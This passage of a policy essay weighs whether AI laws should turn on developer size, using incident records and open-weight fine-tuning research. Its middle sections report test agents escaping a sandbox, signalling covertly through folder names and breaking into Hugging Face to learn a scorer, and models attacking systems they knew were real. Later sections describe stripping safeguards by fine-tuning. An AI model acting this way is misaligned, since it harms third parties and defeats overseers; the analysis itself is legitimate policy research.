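**DeepSeek**, a Chinese company, is the standard example of a small developer with a powerful model. Bommasani and colleagues listed its R1 among the notable frontier models of March 2025, alongside models from Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, counting only direct costs. That would put V3 below any plausible spending threshold. It would probably put V3 below the compute thresholds too, since the European Commission estimates that a training run of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros.

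The $6 million is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent, though. Casper and colleagues call the accounting "myopic" because V3 learned heavily from R1, whose development costs DeepSeek neither published nor included. The figure also covers only one model's direct cost, not a year's research budget, so it doesn't show how far DeepSeek was from spending $1 billion a year. The case does show that the last step to a capable model can be cheap for a firm that already has a strong teacher model, which is a problem for thresholds based only on that step. It doesn't show that a firm could do the whole job for $6 million.

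A laboratory that raises $5 billion, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and sells nothing would look very small if measured by revenue and users. But a thief could still steal its model weights, or the laboratory could use a dangerous model internally. A threshold based on research spending would cover it, and would do so before its first big training run if the law also counted planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. The state laws use revenue, so they would not yet class it as large.

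**A small laboratory inside a conglomerate.** A 40-person laboratory that belongs to a retailer with $50 billion in revenue counts as large under the state laws if it trains a frontier model. Counting the parent's revenue makes sense if the purpose is to exempt firms that can't afford to comply, since the parent can pay. It makes less sense as a measure of danger, because retail revenue doesn't make a model more capable. Bommasani and colleagues worried that thresholds based on the whole company would cover big firms that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids this by requiring a frontier model as well as high revenue.

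OpenAI released o1-mini alongside its larger o1 model in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it was far smaller than o1 and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A few months later, OpenAI released o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. A compute threshold misses models like these. A test based on the developer's size covers them if OpenAI's duties extend to all its models, but it would have missed o1-mini if a small start-up had built it.

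The o1-mini case closely resembles DeepSeek's, since both developers got strong performance from relatively little training compute. o1-mini seems to support regulating firms because it came from a large one, while DeepSeek seems to count against doing so because it was a small one. Each side of the main dispute in this literature chose the example that suited its position.

### Regulating the firm or the model

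Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to firms, and their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past calendar year or plans to in the current one. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office.

Their main premise is that much of the danger comes from a firm's activities as a whole. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons and the other is much weaker but does know. A rule applied to each model separately could miss the combination.

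This is a good argument for putting duties on firms, but it doesn't by itself justify a size threshold, because a laboratory that spends $200 million a year can also lose its secrets or hire a saboteur. To justify a threshold, the argument needs the premise that the most dangerous work happens at firms that spend more than about $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan give some support for this premise. They say that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce and that only five to ten American firms build them. But the lower end of that cost range is well under their threshold.

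They also compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of what the manufacturer does later. Regulators therefore monitor the bank itself, while for drugs they approve the product. The comparison works for a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can change at any time. Published weights are more like the drug, because the developer can't alter the copies afterwards. The comparison also concerns how a bank's risk changes over time, which applies to small banks as much as large ones.

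Their remaining premise is that the list of leading firms and those firms' budgets will change more slowly than the technology, so lawmakers with no technical training can keep up. This seems right for the largest developers, but it doesn't help identify a newcomer that achieves a lot on a small budget.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that a rule's threshold should depend on its purpose. Lawmakers can protect start-ups by exempting firms with low revenue or few staff. To prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities, they should look at how models perform in tests for them, and if they fear widespread disruption, at how widely people use the models. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "generic developer-level thresholds seem to be generally undesirable", because small firms like DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models and big firms in other industries might be covered by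 accident.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. The warning is against "customary" measures, such as headcount, that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and spending on AI research is not one of those. The objection about large companies outside the AI industry doesn't apply to the $1 billion trigger either, because a retailer that spends a few million dollars on AI would fall far below it. Both sides also reject training compute as the only test. Bommasani and colleagues would use it at most as a quick first filter, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use a compute threshold to decide which firms it covers and then regulate everything those firms do.

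A larger part of the disagreement is about which harms count. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly have in mind failures of the firm, such as theft of secrets, sabotage and dangerous internal use. When Bommasani and colleagues discuss thresholds, they have in mind misuse by malicious actors and the effects of widespread deployment. People can misuse a downloaded model regardless of how much its developer spent. DeepSeek is therefore a strong objection to a spending threshold as the only protection against misuse, but a much weaker objection to security rules for the biggest laboratories, which hold valuable secrets whatever DeepSeek does.

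They do disagree about how soon developers with small budgets will be able to build dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues write as if some already can. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat this as a future possibility, and concede that a firm-based regime may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They would still want one for the frontier, but admit that for everything behind it "we do not have any very good answer". DeepSeek's models don't settle the question, because a capable model isn't necessarily a dangerous one. Lawmakers would learn more from tests of whether cheaply trained models give real help with weapons or cyberattacks.

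The other real disagreement is about those tests. Bommasani and colleagues consider test results a promising basis for thresholds, though they are unsure which evaluations can be trusted yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings them under the law. This problem is serious if developers test their own models, but less so if an outside body does the testing, an option Bommasani and colleagues also discuss.

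California's legislature followed neither side. SB 53 uses company revenue, which Ball and Ramakrishnan did not propose and which is close to the kind of customary measure that Bommasani and colleagues warned against. Most of its duties also require both thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, so a developer below either one is exempt from them. A law that applied to developers above either threshold would cover many more of them, including some that pose little danger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the California report with Ball in its advisory group, still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make.

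## Which AI harms grow with developer size

The dispute over DeepSeek was partly about which harms a law should prevent. Size matters far more for some harms than for others. Some grow with a system's reach, the number of people it affects, while others depend on the model's capability. Sexual deepfakes and most fraud need neither a large audience nor an advanced model.

| What drives the harm | Examples | Role of the developer's size |
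|---|---|---|
| Reach | Outages, a flaw in a product with hundreds of millions of users, mass persuasion | A cause, if size means users |
| Capability | Cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, agents that act without authorization | A correlate, since money buys capability first but others catch up |
| Neither | Sexual deepfakes, fraud | Mostly irrelevant |

The categories overlap. A model that can write attack code is more dangerous if a billion people can ask it to.

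### Harms that grow with reach

When Baidu's robotaxi system failed in Wuhan, cars reportedly stopped in traffic and stranded some passengers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) includes the case among 109 new additions to the AI Incident Database, a public archive built mostly from news reports. If Baidu had only ten cars on the road, the failure could have stopped ten at most, so size is a direct cause of this kind of harm.

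Flaws in a chatbot work the same way. Nine of Atherton's cases concern chatbots' effects on the people who talk to them. In one, a California teenager reportedly died of an overdose after repeatedly seeking guidance on drugs, allegedly from ChatGPT. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice seriously harms one user in a million each year. A chatbot with 300 million users harms 300 people a year, and ten smaller developers' chatbots with 30 million users each together harm the same number. Expected loss alone is therefore no reason to hold the larger developer to a higher standard per user. Fixing a flaw in its chatbot does protect ten times as many people as fixing one in a smaller developer's, but that is an argument about the cost of compliance.

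The harm from an outage may grow faster than the developer's size, as it can with bank closures, if the largest service stops and its competitors don't have enough chips to serve all its users. The recorded outages are too small to test this. Kiro, an AI coding tool, was reportedly involved in a 13-hour failure in mainland China, but the service that failed was one Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending.

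The harm from mass persuasion could also grow faster than the audience. A chatbot that slants its political answers might shift 0.1% of votes, which would change the result only in a very close election. But the people behind many influence operations reach their audience through someone else's platform. In Bulgaria, a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles with AI-generated photographs reportedly amplified one party's posts before an election. Almost any image generator could have made the photographs, and Facebook provided the audience. Sometimes the AI developer also owns the platform. For example, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization that tracks AI incidents, counted the alleged harm to teenagers from Meta's recommendation systems as an AI incident.

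The weaker form of the banking premise holds for reach. A failure at a bigger service does more total harm, but there is little evidence that it does more harm per user, except perhaps when the service is hard to replace. Reach should also be measured by number of users rather than by revenue, which the state laws use, because a free product can harm as many people as a paid one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

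The strongest evidence that size matters for capability comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, in pursuit of a goal. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it meant to keep every agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open internet access. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, did most of the damage.

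The agents could install software through a shared package server called Artifactory, which had its own internet connection. On 8 July they worked out how to leave each other messages by naming folders on the server, and they exploited its flaws to reach the internet. Two days later an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secret files, and later another that made the servers run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single worker (a process that handles uploaded datasets) to having administrative access across several clusters of machines.

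OpenAI invited staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to its timeline, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

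The damage was serious for Hugging Face but limited. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials but found no tampering with the public models on its site. The harm fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage that the state laws call catastrophic.

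The agents also gained nothing. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents had already found a way to calculate the flags, but believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. METR thinks that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face thought they wanted to steal the solutions.

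METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

OpenAI's size contributed to the break-in in at least two ways. The company could afford to build a model that discovers unknown flaws in other people's software and to run a huge number of copies at once. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the rest. This is the closest parallel in the AI evidence to a bank's forced sale, where a bank ten times larger causes more than ten times the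 harm. But it is unclear how few agents would have been enough, and a smaller firm might be able to rent the computing power to run a few hundred.

OpenAI's size may also have slowed its response. In late May, an internal team saw the agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. In a laboratory of ten people, whoever saw the message board would probably have told whoever was handling the outage, though a laboratory that small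 might not have had a monitoring tool.

The break-in did not depend on customers or revenue, two of the usual measures of size, because the research model had neither. A start-up with a similar model and no sales could have done the same damage, and the state laws would not count it as large.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

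In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Each time, it identified the system as real but continued. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python programs. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to get further into its infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

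These incidents are weaker evidence that size matters. The models got in by guessing weak passwords and using other well-known techniques. They didn't need to find a new flaw to reach the internet because somebody had left the connection open. A much smaller firm that rented a capable agent and set up its test carelessly could have caused the same harm.

The volume of testing seems to have mattered. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a laboratory that ran a thousand tests would have about a 4% chance of one such run. The comparison is rough, because four of the six runs came from the same faulty scenario, but it suggests that accidents of this kind increase roughly in proportion to the amount of testing a developer does.

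### How far capability depends on size

A developer's size is only an indirect guide to these harms. Large developers reach a dangerous capability first because they can pay for the research and computing power, but once a model has the capability, extra revenue doesn't make it more dangerous. The loss L jumps when a developer reaches the capability, rather than rising smoothly with size as the bank formula assumes. After that, L depends on what the developer does with the capability.

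A size threshold can still work while only large developers have models with these capabilities. OpenAI expects many other models, "including open-source ones", to reach comparable capabilities soon. If OpenAI is right, small firms that alter those models will be able to cause some of the same harms. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its problem as the whole industry's, but Anthropic's incidents also suggest that the problem will spread, because they required so little skill.

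In some cases already, the attacker was not a frontier developer. An autonomous agent from the firm CodeWall reportedly gained unauthorized access to the database of an AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey, and somebody reportedly bypassed Claude's safeguards to help steal Mexican government data. Claude is a large developer's model, so better safeguards at Anthropic might have prevented the theft. Atherton also describes ordinary customers whose agents destroyed their data. An agent in the coding tool Cursor reportedly deleted a company's production database while working on a staging environment. The loss in such a case depends mostly on what the customer let the agent control.

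There is less evidence about biological weapons. None of the eleven categories in Atherton's list covers them, so the argument about size has to rest on how an attack would happen. One person with a sufficiently knowledgeable model might be enough to carry one out, although a popular model reaches more potential attackers. As with cyberattacks, a developer's budget helps to predict whether it has such a model but doesn't determine how many people an attack would kill.

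The banking premise therefore holds only temporarily for harms from capability. It supports stricter duties for the developers that reach a dangerous capability first, but neither duties that keep rising with revenue nor an exemption for a small developer whose model is just as capable.

### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

In October 2023 someone made and shared fake nude images of girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfake technology developers* lists Clothoff, a "nudify" app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, among the tools allegedly involved. In a later case, pupils at a Louisiana middle school circulated similar images and showed them on a school bus. According to the database, which lists the developer as unknown, the school expelled an affected student after she got into a fight.

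The size of the developer made no difference to these students. One image is enough to cause the harm, and making it doesn't take a frontier model. The harm also differs from a bank failure because it happens when a nudify service works as its operator intended. A bank's owners don't want it to fail, so a capital rule aligns with their interests. The operator of a nudify service has no such interest in preventing the harm, and a rule that applies only above a size threshold would not cover most such services.

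Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude identity fraud and child sexual abuse material from their proposed rules for large developers. They note that both are already illegal, and accept that these uses of AI may need new laws too. This division seems right because a ban on the conduct can apply to everyone, whatever their revenue.

Fraud is the largest category among Atherton's new cases, with 22 of the 109. A man in Ohio reportedly authorized $20,000 in charges after seeing a fake video of Elton John. The size of the AI developer is again mostly irrelevant to the harm, but the size of the platform that spreads the video can matter a lot. Atherton told TIME that news reports about such scams implicate Meta when the video circulates on Facebook or Instagram, but don't mention the tool that made it. Meta once projected that 10% of its revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods,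 a figure it has since called rough and "overly-inclusive".

Large developers' products can cause this harm too. X users reportedly prompted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to sexualize images of Renée Good after her killing in Minneapolis. A popular chatbot with poor filters can let people make such images even if they would never have looked for a nudify app, so the number of victims may rise with the number of users. But a small service built for abuse probably does more harm per user than a general chatbot does, which is the opposite of what the banking premise requires.

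### Why incident counts don't settle the matter

One way to test this would be to see which developers cause the most incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to classify about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, puts OpenAI's share at 14% and Meta's at 10%. An earlier count by Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, found that five large companies (Facebook, Tesla, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) featured in more than 35% of the incidents recorded by then.

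It is hard to tell whether these shares support size-based rules. MIT calculated its percentages only from incidents whose developer was among the ten most frequently reported, so a small firm with one incident can't appear in them. Nobody has identified the developer in almost half of all incidents. Surfshark's list includes Tesla, whose 40 incidents are weak evidence about the risks of training a frontier model.

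What counts as one incident also varies. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the OpenAI break-in (number 1604) and one for the images at the Louisiana school. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry with a machine-written description, covers three victims, and a later entry in the same monitor appears to cover the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins again.

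Developers also differ in how hard they look for incidents. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic contacted had noticed the intrusion, so those cases might never have entered any database if Anthropic hadn't searched its records. A smaller developer with the same problem but nobody to search its records would appear to have had no incidents. A large company that discloses what it finds can even have other developers' incidents listed on its database page. AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* includes a Chinese surveillance tool that its makers had reportedly built on Meta's Llama model. OpenAI found the tool because one of the tool's makers had allegedly used OpenAI's technology to debug the code.

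Large companies also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. According to the AI Incident Database, companies are often best placed to record incidents, but a record of harm can help someone sue them. That risk became obvious in March 2026, when a jury found against Meta and Google in a social media addiction case, with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting. It is therefore uncertain whether the counts overstate large developers' share of incidents overall.

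Journalists write more about famous companies, so databases built on news cover those companies more heavily too. The database links 12 reports to the OpenAI break-in and one to the Louisiana case. Its contents also depend on what the editors search for. Atherton had been searching news from the Balkans for missed cases, so his batch includes a run of fake medical advertisements from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, many of them from 2024.

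Even a complete count of incidents would need adjusting for the number of users. A developer with 500 million users and 50 incidents has one incident for every 10 million users. A developer with 100,000 users and one incident has a rate a hundred times higher, but would look fifty times safer if only totals were compared. Perhaps nobody knows how many people use nudify apps or open-weight models.

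The comparison with banks also depends on how severe each incident was, which these data don't yet measure reliably. In a small pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *How is AI harming us?*, also from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample of reported incidents and that readers should treat the trends as indicative.

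Better reporting would fix some of this. Ziosi and co-authors describe California's law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. The law requires firms to report critical safety incidents whether or not journalists are interested. But this requirement covers only firms that train frontier models, so a nudify service or a company that only runs someone else's model doesn't have to report anything under it.

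We can't learn much about rare catastrophes by counting past incidents. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years, so a decade without one is little evidence that the risk is zero. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $10 million a year, the same as 500 scams a year of $20,000 each. An incident database would list the scams but, in most decades, no such disaster.

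## Open-weight models and small fine-tuners

A small company that downloads a model's published weights has much the same capability as the firm that paid to train the model, so the company's size doesn't reliably indicate what its models can do.

### How capability leaves the developer

When a developer publishes weights, usually on a site such as Hugging Face, other people download them, fine-tune them, and often upload the altered version for others to use or alter. The developer can't undo any of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is an open-weight model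 that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI found the same flaw in that model, it could publish a corrected version, but anyone could keep using the old one.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer also can't observe how people use them or trace misuse to a source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, a company that sells access to a closed model can look for suspicious requests and ban the customer who sends them. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety organization. They argue that open release makes misuse and accidents harder to manage, but leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

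When a developer releases a model's weights, it keeps the original, anyone else can get a copy, and no accounts record who has one. A bank's liabilities stay on its books, where the authorities can find and settle them if it fails. Selling a loan to investors is closer to releasing weights, because the risk leaves the bank's books, but the bank no longer has the loan and the buyers can't copy it.

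### What it costs to alter a model

Fine-tuning a model can take a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it originally. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens to see whether an attacker could add dangerous knowledge. Each token takes about the same computation in both cases, so the fine-tuning used about 1/1,800 of the computation of the original training. It took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $136 at a hypothetical $4 per chip-hour.

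These were small models, with 6.9 billion parameters. A model a hundred times larger that uses all its parameters on every token needs about a hundred times as much computation per token, so the same fine-tuning would cost nearly $14,000. Larger models also need far more memory. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in summer 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

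That protection weakens with time, because smaller models improve too. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

How much a fine-tuner needs to spend also depends on the change. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and undoing that training costs little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that researchers had shown by 2023 that further training could undo it in open-weight models generally. Developers have since tried to make safeguards that survive tampering. O'Brien and colleagues write that attackers could consistently undo the existing ones within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. They quote Jain and colleagues' earlier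 explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying capabilities in place. If so, a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still have the knowledge to do so, and an attacker has to remove only the wrapper.

A fine-tuner can also weaken the safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on ordinary Wikipedia text, one of the leading methods for suppressing dangerous knowledge quickly stopped working. A small firm that adapts an open model to its own documents could weaken its safeguards without anyone noticing, especially if it never tests the result for safety.

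Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Citing the Internet Watch Foundation and a 2025 study by Hawkins and colleagues, among others, they also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The number of altered models is a poor measure of harm, because one popular model may do more damage than a thousand that nobody downloads. But the people who made these models didn't need a frontier developer's budget.

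### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Removing a model's refusals matters only if the model could do something dangerous once it complied. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but could not have trained such a model from scratch. That budget is much larger than a typical small fine-tuner's. They trained gpt-oss further with OpenAI's own methods, first to stop it refusing and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

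The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and lost little general ability. It improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer, but it still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model that attackers could already download. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

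The cybersecurity training, on 264 hacking puzzles, raised the model's score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model the researchers tested scored zero without hints. The failures were mostly of general competence, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach, and hacking practice didn't fix them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI was judging its own release, although it published more about its worst case than developers of open models usually do. Wallace and colleagues also say that a real attacker might do better, because their own training data was small, their tools were simple, and they did not try putting back the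 biology text that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

These tests are good evidence that fine-tuning could not make gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3 in 2025, but weak evidence about later models, which start out more capable. The cybersecurity result may also be less reassuring than it looks, because the model failed for lack of general competence, which developers improve with every generation.

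OpenAI's decision depended partly on marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what attackers can already get. Marginal risk is a reasonable test for a single model, but it can mislead over a series of releases. Suppose each new open model is 5% more capable than the best existing one, and each developer considers 5% too little to matter. After 15 releases the best open model is twice as capable, though no single release looked dangerous. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. The problem gets worse as the number of developers grows, since each can truthfully say that others have already released models almost as capable.

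### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If fine-tuning easily removes the safeguards around a model, a developer could try to keep the model from learning anything dangerous in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering biology text related to weapons out of the training data. A list of keywords flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small model then checked some of them. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

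The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. They also resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

Filtering leaves an important gap because a filtered model could still answer a question when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. None of the defences they tried survived an attack that combined such passages with fine-tuning. An attacker who already has the dangerous documents may need less help from a model, but the model could still explain them. The tests also used multiple-choice questions and similar exercises on related but harmless knowledge, so they did not directly measure the ability to make a weapon.

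OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. The two results may be compatible, because half of the text on a subject may be enough for a model to learn it.

Work from 2026 mostly supports filtering pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which undoing the filtering took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute. In one, Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced knowledge of the unwanted subject more in larger models. This is encouraging, but Kimi K3 is about 1,500 times larger than the largest of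 these.

Filtering may also work better for some dangers than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as an open question which capabilities filtering works for. Cybersecurity looks especially hard because attacking and defending software require much of the same knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that filtering is difficult for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but considers it the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak.

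Only the developer that trains the original model can filter its training data, because the model has already learned from that data by the time a fine-tuner downloads the weights.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The most capable models are still closed, so a small firm that relies on published weights is somewhat behind the frontier. Researchers measure the gap by how much earlier a closed model reached the same score as an open one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months on its general capability index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

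In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI tested them on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It put the overall lag at four to seven months. That range seems slightly too low for V4-Pro, which did worse on the long attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not itself at the frontier.

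| Measurement | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, October 2025 | Average of the best | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | Average of the best | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber tests, models from January to September 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 months; 5 months |
| AISI, simulated 32-step attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | Just under 7 months; more than 7 months |
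| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Months measure the lag only roughly. The four-month lag on Epoch's general index corresponds to eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Still, the figures are all well under a year. A developer's size therefore predicts its capability for roughly four to seven months, after which anyone with the hardware can run an open model about as good as what only the leading laboratories had before. California reviews its legal definitions once a year, so an open model may catch up between reviews.

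An open model can be well behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, although it was six or seven months behind the best closed models.

A lag also doesn't show that open models will have any particular dangerous ability in half a year. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 that July, it was still well below the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi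 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). CAISI came to a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the most cyber-capable open model when it was released.

The lag may also overstate how far behind an attacker is. A closed model may be more capable, but its developer can block an attack or ban the person attempting it. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of the open models. A long run on a simulated network also cost less with the open models, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI sees the lag mainly as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have similar models without the safeguards.

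### Whether duties on the original developer are enough

A defender of size-based rules can reasonably reply that the dangerous capability still came from an expensive training run, so the law can put its duties on whoever paid for that run and leave small fine-tuners alone. Ansari reports that Williams and co-authors similarly think voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer should come before direct regulation of the firms that adapt its models.

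Much of this is right. A regulator can examine one release decision far more easily than thousands of later alterations. The original developer can filter the training data, run worst-case tests and decide against publishing, whereas a small fine-tuner has no control over the copies that other people hold. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set more cautious limits before an open release than before a closed one, because they will have little control afterwards.

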